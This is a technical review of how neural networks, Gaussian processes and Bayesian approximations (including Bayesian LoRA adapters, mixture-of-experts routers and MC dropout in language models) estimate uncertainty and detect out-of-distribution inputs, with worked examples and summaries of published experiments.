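The linear kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$ corresponds to a line through the origin whose slope has a standard normal prior. Its posterior variance is $9 - 81/10 = 0.9$ at $x = 3$ and 0 at $x = 0$. The variance is lowest at an input where the model has no data, because every line through the origin predicts 0 there.

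The table also includes the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose weight and bias variance parameters are set to 1.

| Input $x$ | Squared-exponential | Linear | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 5.82 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 3 (training point) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

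The ReLU network's variance is lower at 1 and 2 than at its only training point. More data fix this particular fault: with a hundred observations at $x = 3$, the variance there falls to 0.01, the lowest of these six inputs. But the linear model's variance remains lowest at 0 however many observations it gets.

### Why one kernel follows the data

The squared-exponential kernel is suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs because its prior variance is the same everywhere and its covariance shrinks with distance. Only nearby observations therefore reduce the variance. This reduction resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates how common an input is by placing a small bump on every training point and adding up the bumps. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the uncertainty as roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs.

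Posterior variance only loosely tracks how common an input is, because each repeated observation reduces the variance by less than the one before. One observation at a point lowers the variance from 1 to 0.5, and a hundred lower it to 0.01. Common and fairly rare inputs can therefore both have little uncertainty, while regions without data keep nearly all of theirs.

The ReLU kernel has neither property. Its prior variance in the example is $1.5 + x^2/2$, which grows from 1.5 at the origin to 51.5 at $x = 10$. Its covariance does not measure closeness either, since the function's value at 3 has a larger covariance with its value at 10 (16.5) than with itself (6). D'Angelo and Henning conclude that using such a network's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs has no principled justification yet, which does not prove that it will fail.

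Other architectures come closer to the squared-exponential kernel. A wide hidden layer with cosine activations has a kernel that depends mostly on the distance between inputs. The same is true of a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond most strongly to inputs near a centre. However, if the prior places those centres near the origin, the network's prior variance shrinks away from the origin, and its predictions become confident far from the data.

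### From two-dimensional examples to digits

D'Angelo and Henning compared these kernels on 20 training points in two groups, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They then used HMC to sample the posteriors of finite networks. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network, so the ReLU kernel's behaviour also occurred in finite networks.

A second dataset had 50 training points on two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or between the rings. The squared-exponential kernel and RBF networks showed high uncertainty in these empty regions, but ReLU networks did not. Foong and colleagues had found that the Gaussian process limit of a ReLU network was much less certain between two groups of data than at the groups. The results are compatible, because an exact posterior's uncertainty can rise in a single gap and still fail to track where the data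 lie in a more complicated arrangement.

For images, D'Angelo and Henning split the MNIST digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, and trained a separate model on 1,000 images of each pair. They treated the two labels as −1 and 1, which turns classification into regression and keeps inference exact. The table gives averages over the five pairs. The last two columns show how well the spread of the predictions distinguished the pair's two digits from the other eight and from pictures of clothing.

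| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, length 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared-exponential, length 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared-exponential, length 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The squared-exponential kernel has the better theoretical justification, but it did not detect unfamiliar images better than the ReLU kernel. On the other digits, its results at the two longer length scales differed little from the ReLU kernel's compared with the variation between pairs, which has a standard deviation of about 0.06. On clothing, the ReLU kernel did best of the four.

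The likely reason is that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some clothing pictures were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so no length could have separated all the clothing from all the digits. A short length left some test digits outside the region of low uncertainty, and a long one included some clothing.

Despite its high scores, the ReLU kernel failed on some individual images, giving one test digit much higher uncertainty than one of the clothing pictures. When D'Angelo and Henning examined two-dimensional slices through the space of images, the points with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

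An AUROC of 0.995 is still hard to reconcile with the claim that common architectures are unsuited to OOD detection. So are the HMC results on CIFAR-10, where the sampled posterior did slightly better than a deep ensemble. D'Angelo and Henning reply that everything except familiar data is OOD, so no practical set of tests can cover all of it. Even at 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are $256^{784}$ possible greyscale images, a number with almost 1,900 digits.

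This reply is a sound objection to claims of a guarantee, but it is a weaker reason to predict failure. Most of those images look like noise, and few users will encounter them. Good results on clothing images are useful evidence for someone who expects clothing. Henning and colleagues also acknowledged in the earlier paper that their experiments covered only low-dimensional problems.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest a test that needs no collection of unfamiliar inputs: sample inputs from the regions where the model is most certain, and check whether they resemble the training data. If a digit classifier is certain about images that look like static, its low uncertainty does not indicate familiarity. The squared-exponential kernel does well on this test in small examples, but neither it nor the ReLU kernel does well on digit images.

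They also object to using OOD benchmarks to judge approximate inference methods. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior would detect a given set of images, a high score does not show that an approximation is close to that posterior.

### Better predictions can mean weaker warnings

Prior knowledge that improves predictions can also reduce the uncertainty that would reveal an unfamiliar input. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with 35 noisy observations of a sine wave at inputs between 0 and 12.5. They compare a squared-exponential kernel with a periodic kernel, which assumes that the function repeats.

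The periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the squared-exponential kernel. It also had a higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6), a standard Bayesian criterion for choosing between models. But a periodic kernel treats inputs a whole number of periods apart as the same input. With a single observation at $x = 3$ and a noise variance of 1, its posterior variance would be 0.5 both at 3 and a hundred periods later, where the squared-exponential kernel would give almost 1.

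PAC-Bayes theory gives a more general reason for the conflict. It sets upper limits on a model's expected error, one of which depends on the training error and on how far the posterior is from the prior. A prior restricted to plausible functions can keep both small. High uncertainty away from the data instead requires a prior with many functions that agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere.

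Whether the periodic model's confidence is a fault depends on what the user wants to detect. If the wave continues, the model's predictions will still be good a hundred periods later, and a warning would be a false alarm. But if the wave stops at 13, the model will make confident errors. No one can tell from observations up to 12.5 which will happen.

Experiments with photographs show a similar conflict. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure. This technique adds unrelated images to the training set and teaches the network to give every class the same probability on them. It improved detection on most datasets of new classes but reduced accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of known classes.

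The same paper points out that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to many changes in the input. A convolutional network should give the same answer when a cat moves to another part of the picture, so its predictions are a poor way to detect that the cat has moved. A hospital that receives scans from a new machine has to decide whether it wants the model to read them correctly or to flag them as different.

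### Inputs far from all the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence almost always approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gaps between the class scores then grow linearly with $\alpha$, so the softmax function assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

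The theorem requires only that no two classes have scores with the same slope in that region. Temperature scaling does not help, because the gap between scores still grows after it is divided by a constant, so the same result occurs farther from the data. By contrast, if an RBF network's scores are sums of bumps around the training points, they all approach zero far from those points, and each of $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$.

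Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. For images, they propose a training method related to outlier exposure. They fill half of each batch with artificial noise images, alter each one slightly to find the version on which the network is most confident, and train the network to be less confident on that version. They report much lower confidence on noise and on some unrelated image collections, with similar accuracy on the original task.

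Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that uncertainty about the weights can keep confidence below 100%. Their theorems cover two classes and a Gaussian distribution over either all the weights or only those in the last layer. If the score for an input has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average probability of the positive class is approximately

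$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}$$

Far from the data, $m$ and $s$ both grow in proportion to distance, so $z$ approaches a constant. Because $z$ always has the same sign as $m$, adding this uncertainty to a trained network never changes its predicted class. Users can therefore add a Laplace approximation to an existing classifier without losing accuracy, as long as they predict with this formula.

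An example with one positive feature $\phi$ shows how much the result guarantees. Suppose the last-layer weight has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so that $m = 2\phi$ and $s = \phi$. The Bayesian network is 84% confident at $\phi = 1$ and 96% confident at $\phi = 10$, and its confidence barely rises as $\phi$ grows further. A single network with a weight of 2 would be more than 99.999% confident at $\phi = 10$.

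The limit is less reassuring when the posterior is narrow. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the confidence approaches 99.8%, and with 0.1 it approaches a value about one part in $10^{14}$ below 100%. More training data usually narrow the distribution of the last layer's weights, which raises the limit. A wider prior lowers it, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

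A limit on confidence also isn't enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. In the example, confidence rises from 84% to 96% as the input moves away, so a detector that uses the highest class probability would rank the remote input as more familiar than the near one. The standard deviation of the raw score rises from 1 to 10, so it would be a better signal here.

Confidence would fall back to 50% only if the variance of the score grew faster than the square of the distance. D'Angelo and Henning cite a 2021 follow-up to Kristiadi's paper, *An infinite-feature extension for Bayesian ReLU nets that fixes their asymptotic overconfidence*. Judging by its title, it addresses this remaining overconfidence by extending the model with infinitely many features. Such a fix matters most for measurements without natural limits and helps less with photographs, where an unfamiliar image can be close to the training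 data.

### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the source

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty cannot reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs, even if that uncertainty is accurate. The classifier estimates which of its known labels fits an image, while OOD detection is meant to determine whether the image came from a different source than the training data. A classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar image or confident about the label of an unfamiliar one.

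Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network should be unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also about as certain on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no known class, as on familiar images.

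These two tests used the uncertainty of single networks, so they are not direct evidence against BNNs. D'Angelo and Henning had already recommended measuring disagreement between sampled networks instead, so that familiar but ambiguous images are not classified as unfamiliar.

Disagreement tends to shrink as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. Li and colleagues tested this with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of the MAP solution.

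Li and colleagues' argument that the posterior settles on one set of weights with infinite data is too general, because this happens only if the data constrain every weight. In a network trained on images of digits, for example, the weights attached to border pixels that are always black keep their prior distribution however many images are used. D'Angelo and Henning likewise note that uncertainty outside the range of the training data may never vanish. Li and colleagues' argument applies best to last-layer methods, where a few hundred features can vary enough in the training data to constrain every weight.

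The remaining uncertainty may still be of little use for detecting a new class. The random border weights respond to a bright border whether the image shows a digit or a shoe. Last-layer methods are also limited by the fixed features they receive. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537. A distribution over the weights of all layers might include networks that tell cats from dogs, but the training labels would not make those networks more probable.

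*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes part of the confusion to researchers using the word "epistemic" for several different quantities. The paper defines uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the expected loss of the best available action under the model's own predictions. This is the variance for squared-error loss and the entropy for logarithmic loss. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty would fall, on average, with unlimited further data.

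On this definition, how much uncertainty is reducible depends on which data will arrive. Suppose a pet classifier's prediction for a picture of a giraffe is uncertain. Much of this uncertainty would count as irreducible if all future training images show cats and dogs, but it becomes reducible if someone plans to collect pictures of giraffes. This is because images of cats and dogs may never determine how the classifier should respond to giraffes. D'Angelo and Henning raise a related question about whether uncertainty that familiar data can never remove should still be called epistemic.

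Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, only estimates the reducible part, and Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the estimate can be poor when data are scarce. Wimmer and colleagues' example, in which a learner gives equal weight to every probability of heads, illustrates why. The learner's total uncertainty about a coin toss is 1 bit, of which 0.28 bits count as epistemic. Unlimited tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, and none of it if the coin is fair. The estimate of 0.28 bits is the correct average over all those probabilities, but it is wrong for both of these coins.

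Bickford Smith and colleagues also call it misleading to claim that epistemic uncertainty rises with distance from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. Both kinds of uncertainty describe a model's beliefs, which can be confident and wrong, as in the extreme case of the two-function model. The researchers conclude that uncertainty alone cannot show whether to trust a model, and that users need to compare its predictions with an outside reference.

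*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) accepts much of this criticism but includes the outside reference in its measure of risk. The measure has terms for the model's uncertainty and a bias term for the mismatch with the reference. The bias term could account for confident errors in an evaluation, but a deployed classifier usually has no reference answer for an unfamiliar input.

Modelling the density of the inputs directly may look like the obvious alternative, especially since the squared-exponential kernel seemed suitable because it follows that density. Li and colleagues object that a low density is not the same as a high probability of coming from another source. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio

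$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

In one example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The inputs −3 and 3 are equally rare among familiar data, but 3 is about 55 times more likely under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely. Flagging inputs with low density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86, even if that density is exactly right, compared with 0.92 for flagging large values of $x$.

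The better rule requires knowing that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger, and a detector for unknown objects has no such information. Li and colleagues consider an extra class for "anything else" the most natural way to supply that information, but they find that the class works only when its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it was inaccurate on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

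## Large pretrained models and language models

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Language models have billions of weights and learn from far more varied data, so the earlier findings may not carry over to them. Some evidence also suggests that the disagreement between sampled models, which is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, shrinks as networks grow.

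### Larger networks, less disagreement

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, measured how mutual information depends on network width and training set size. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks, and single networks with MC dropout at a rate of 0.5, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They expected mutual information to fall with more data and rise with more weights, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

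On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it had been expected to peak. The problem did not show up in accuracy, because the larger networks were generally at least as accurate as the smaller ones.

The researchers tested OOD detection by running the CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers. The AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data, which means the networks' predictions differed from one another more on CIFAR-10 images than on house numbers. Detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data.

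Fellaji and Pennerath overstate the case when they describe the fall in uncertainty with width as contrary to theory. If the prior variances shrink with width in the usual way, the exact posterior's predictions approach those of a Gaussian process, so their uncertainty should level off rather than keep growing. For MC dropout, Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for a simple model predicts a fall, with ten times as many units giving about a tenth of the variance. An AUROC below 0.5 is a more serious fault than low average uncertainty.

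### Averages of averages

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for the loss of disagreement. Suppose the probability that a network assigns to some class has a variance of 0.04 across training runs. If each model is really an average of ten independent networks, the variance between models falls to

$$\frac{0.04}{10} = 0.004$$

although the input is no more familiar than before. Sub-models inside one network would probably share many features and make similar errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance would fall only to 0.022.

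The same averaging changes how the standard formula divides uncertainty. Suppose four networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits are epistemic. Averaging each 0.9 with a 0.1 gives two combined models that both predict 0.5, so the epistemic part falls to zero and the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric. A detector that uses entropy would give the same result as before, because the overall average has not changed, but one that uses mutual information would miss the input.

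Kirsch first tested this with explicit groups of networks. On a sine curve with four training points, he compared ten groups and increased the size of each from one network to 64. As the groups grew, they disagreed less, even far from the data. He then split 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. With larger groups, mutual information on images of house numbers fell and the AUROC declined modestly.

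Part of that decline may come from the number of groups. If single networks have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected variance across $S$ groups of $M$ networks, dividing by $S$ as usual, is

$$\frac{S-1}{S}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

This is $0.96\sigma^2$ for 24 single networks and $0.042\sigma^2$ for two groups of twelve. Averaging within groups makes the second value 12 times smaller, and having only two groups nearly halves it again. A spread calculated from two values also varies a lot by chance, which can change the ranking of images. The sine curve experiment avoided this problem because it always used ten groups.

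Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network already averages over many internal sub-models, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. He confirmed that mutual information falls as width increases on MNIST, but the AUROC for detecting images of clothing rose slightly. These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, and the ranking stays the same if disagreement shrinks by the same factor on every input. A fixed threshold would still fail. If it flags variances above 0.01, it catches an input with a variance of 0.04 but misses the same input when its variance shrinks to 0.004.

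Kirsch looked for hidden sub-models in one wide MNIST network by training ten masks, each keeping a different part of its weights. The masked networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. However, the training objective rewarded the masks for being different, so it may have caused some of this disagreement. The entropy of the masked networks' average prediction was also worse at detecting images of clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

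In large pretrained image models, Kirsch removed the step that averages features across the image and treated the predictions from different regions as ensemble members. When he discarded the images on which a ResNet's regions disagreed most, accuracy on the rest improved more than when he discarded images by the original network's entropy, but calibration was worse. Regions can disagree because the object occupies only one corner, so their disagreement does not clearly measure epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising and acknowledges that they do not prove his hypothesis.

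He also connects the loss of disagreement with a theory of infinitely wide networks, under which all training runs would end at the same function. That requires more than width. For squared error, such a network's prediction after training is

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y} - f_0(X)\big)$$

where $f_0$ is the network's function before training, $X$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the training inputs and labels, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ and $K$ contain kernel values as in a Gaussian process. The kernel is the same for every run, but $f_0$ is usually random. At an input where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is zero, each network keeps its starting value, so the networks still disagree. They agree everywhere only if they also start from the same function, for example zero.

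### A distribution over a small part of a language model

None of those experiments involved language models. There, a distribution over every weight is rarely practical, so researchers usually give one to a small set of added or selected weights and leave the rest fixed. LoRA, the method that adds small trainable matrices to a pretrained model, is a natural candidate. It replaces a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with

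$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $B$ has 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows, the two new matrices together have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

A Laplace approximation can fit a Gaussian around an already trained adapter and carry the uncertainty through to the answer probabilities, for example with the linearised formula. The full covariance matrix for this one adapter would still take about 17 gigabytes, so a practical method has to simplify it.

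Variational methods instead learn the widths of the Gaussians during fine-tuning, as IVON did in the 2025 LoRA experiments. One can also skip the extra training by adding Gaussian noise to a finished adapter and increasing the noise until the score on held-out questions starts to fall. But one can't tell from held-out questions of a familiar kind how much uncertainty is appropriate for unfamiliar ones, as the example with two weights and two prior widths showed.

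The effect of adding noise to $B$ and $A$ also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying $B$ by ten and dividing $A$ by ten leaves the product $BA$ unchanged. But if $B$ and $A$ are both the number 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each gives the product a standard deviation of about 0.14. If $B$ is 10 and $A$ is 0.1, the same noise gives the product a standard deviation of about 1.

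Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) discuss a more general form of this problem in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They say that arguably the most fundamental flaw of Laplace and similar Gaussian approximations is that they depend on how the weights are parameterized.

All these methods represent uncertainty about the fine-tuning, not about what the model learned in pretraining. If the frozen weights contain a false association, every sampled model starts with it. The last-layer methods in the 2019 benchmark had a similar weakness, because every sampled last layer received the same features.

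### Bayesian routers in a mixture of experts

Many language models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The router compares the token's vector $u$ with a learned vector for each expert, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and selects the experts with the highest probabilities.

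Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis at Imperial College London, made the choice of experts probabilistic in an IBM model with three billion weights. Each router chooses among 40 experts using a vector of 1,536 numbers for each, so it has about 61,000 weights. When Li added slight noise to the inputs of the ordinary routers, the overlap between the sets of experts chosen with and without the noise averaged only 0.65, where 1 means no change. The average was 0.82 with MC dropout and 0.90 with the best variational router.

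To keep the comparison fair, Li fine-tuned the plain model first and started every Bayesian version from the resulting weights. The dropout version used a rate of 0.05 and 35 random masks. The variational versions put a Gaussian on the experts' scores instead of on the weights. For each token, a small extra network predicts a correction $\Delta\mu$ to the original scores and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\beta$ times the divergence from a standard Gaussian around the original scores. For $N$ experts, this divergence is

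$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \|\Delta\mu\|^2 - N - \log|\Sigma|\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances, and $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The mean-field version treats the experts' scores as independent, while the other version also learns correlations between them.

At prediction time, a variational router draws several sets of scores, converts each set into probabilities, and averages them before picking the experts. The chosen experts then run only once, so the samples don't produce separate predictions whose disagreement could be measured. The main warning signal is the entropy of the model's single prediction.

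In a BNN, all the examples share one set of weights, so more examples usually narrow the posterior over those weights. The variational routers instead give each token its own distribution and divergence penalty, so doubling the training set doesn't change the balance between fit and penalty. That balance depends on $\beta$, which Li had to tune carefully.

For the OOD test, Li fine-tuned the model on elementary science questions and checked whether its uncertainty distinguished them from medical entrance exam questions. Li considers this a representative large shift. The last column uses the best signal from inside the router, such as the variance of the scores.

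| Router | AUROC, entropy of the prediction | AUROC, best router signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.762 | 0.679 |
| MC dropout | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| Variational, mean-field | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Variational, with correlations | 0.853 | 0.844 |
| Learned temperature | 0.812 | 0.683 |

MC dropout improved detection by three percentage points, and the better variational router improved it by nine. The variance of the router's scores worked much better than the entropy of its choice of experts, but the ordinary entropy of the prediction was better than both for every version in the table. The last router learns a temperature that sets how randomly it chooses experts for each token. This temperature should have risen on unfamiliar questions, but it detected them no better than chance (0.512), which Li attributes to a training failure.

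This experiment may measure difficulty as much as unfamiliarity. Medical exam questions are harder than elementary science questions, so even a model trained on many of them could be less certain about them. Each question also has a correct answer among the choices, whereas a photograph of an unknown class has no correct label among the classifier's options. The pretraining text probably included a good deal about medicine, so the questions may be unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data.

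The Bayesian routers were about as accurate as the plain model on the science questions and better calibrated, reducing ECE by more than 94% in the best case. The thesis calls temperature scaling a very strong baseline for calibration, but it compares the Bayesian routers only with the plain router and one that samples experts at a fixed temperature. Temperature scaling, which rescales the plain model's final scores using one extra parameter, might have achieved much of the same gain.

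The results in the table come from changing the layers that reacted most to noise, and this choice of layers made a large difference. When Li used dropout only in the last router, the AUROC was 0.762, no better than the plain model's. Bayesian routing adds little computation, about 2.3% for MC dropout and 1.1% for the router with correlations, because only the routers are sampled. Li tested one model on only multiple-choice questions, and notes that other models may not have such clearly sensitive layers.

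### Dropout in models that never trained with it

MC dropout requires a network trained with dropout, and fewer language models are now trained that way. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, but *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) notes that no dropout is reported for recent open models such as LLaMA. A model trained on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, so it needs dropout less.

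Liu and colleagues tested whether language models should be pretrained without dropout. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, which predict the next token. Models without dropout predicted held-out text better. The Pythia models were also better at recognising grammatical sentences, and BERT was better at answering questions after fine-tuning. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was still worse than not using it. The largest model tested had 1.4 billion weights, but developers who train larger models also leave out dropout.

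A user can still turn on dropout in such a model at prediction time, but the derivation by Gal and Ghahramani no longer applies, because training never fitted the distribution that the masks create. In the one-weight example, suppose ordinary training finds a slope of 2. Adding dropout afterwards at a rate of 0.1, with the usual rescaling, gives a slope of either 0 or 2.22. The prediction at $x = 5$ then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.3. At a rate of 0.2, the standard deviation rises to 5. The relative spread depends on the rate the user chooses, not on the amount of data.

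The masks may also do more damage in these models. Liu and colleagues found that one method of editing facts worked better on BERT models trained without dropout. They suggest that a network trained with dropout stores several independent copies of a fact, while one trained without it stores the fact in one place. If so, a random mask could remove a fact entirely from a network trained without dropout, and the spread of the outputs would partly depend on where the fact was stored. They did not test MC dropout, so this remains a conjecture.

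Dropout can be brought back during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT, and Li added it to the routers during fine-tuning. This lets the network adapt to the dropout masks, but it means that using MC dropout requires training the model for it. Seligmann and colleagues found that MC dropout was the least accurate method in their tests of toxic comment detection with DistilBERT, which is a reason to check its accuracy as well.

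### The case for Bayesian methods at scale

Papamarkou and colleagues nevertheless argue that large models make Bayesian methods more necessary. The 25 authors include several researchers who produced the critical results described earlier, such as Laurence Aitchison, Agustinus Kristiadi and Andrew Gordon Wilson. They expect Bayesian methods to make better use of small datasets, adapt to new data and indicate higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They think these methods suit fine-tuning, because its datasets are often small and mistakes can have serious consequences.

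In 2024, they described Bayesian approaches to language models as relatively unexplored and wrote that the field needed more meaningful applications to get beyond proof of concept. They named scalability as the main obstacle. In their view, uncertainty estimates should need no more computation than ordinary training and should not make predictions worse. Otherwise, it might be wiser to spend the computation on a better model.

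Later results have weakened the objection about computation but do not fully meet this standard. Li's routers come close on one model because they leave nearly all the weights fixed. The samplers that Sommer and Rügamer recommend still roughly double the training time, and their largest example is far smaller than a modern language model. David Rügamer is an author of both position papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

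The evidence on adapting to new data is less favourable. Papamarkou and colleagues list updating a posterior with new evidence as a strength of Bayesian methods, but the common approximations that Pituk and colleagues tested lost information from earlier data. The theoretical advantage requires exact inference, which is infeasible for a language model.

A small fine-tuning dataset does not guarantee that a BNN will have an advantage either. When Raina and Schmah started from a pretrained image network, the BNN's lead in OOD detection almost disappeared. The 2025 results with IVON and LoRA are more encouraging, but they concern accuracy and calibration on related questions.

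Papamarkou and colleagues illustrate the need for better uncertainty estimates with a chemistry question from January 2024. They gave two chatbots the molecular formula for sulfuric acid in text form and asked whether its name was osmium tetroxide. Bing Chat said yes with 100% confidence, and LLaMA-2-70B said yes with 90% confidence. Both systems are now old, but a Bayesian method would still have to give wrong answers like these lower confidence.

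Averaging over sampled models would reduce the probability of the wrong answer only if some of them gave it a low probability. With a Bayesian adapter, all the sampled models share the pretrained weights, where the error probably originated. The chatbots also generated the percentages in the example as text, so better token probabilities would not necessarily change those numbers. Li leaves free-form answers to future work, so the thesis does not show whether Bayesian routing would reduce such errors.
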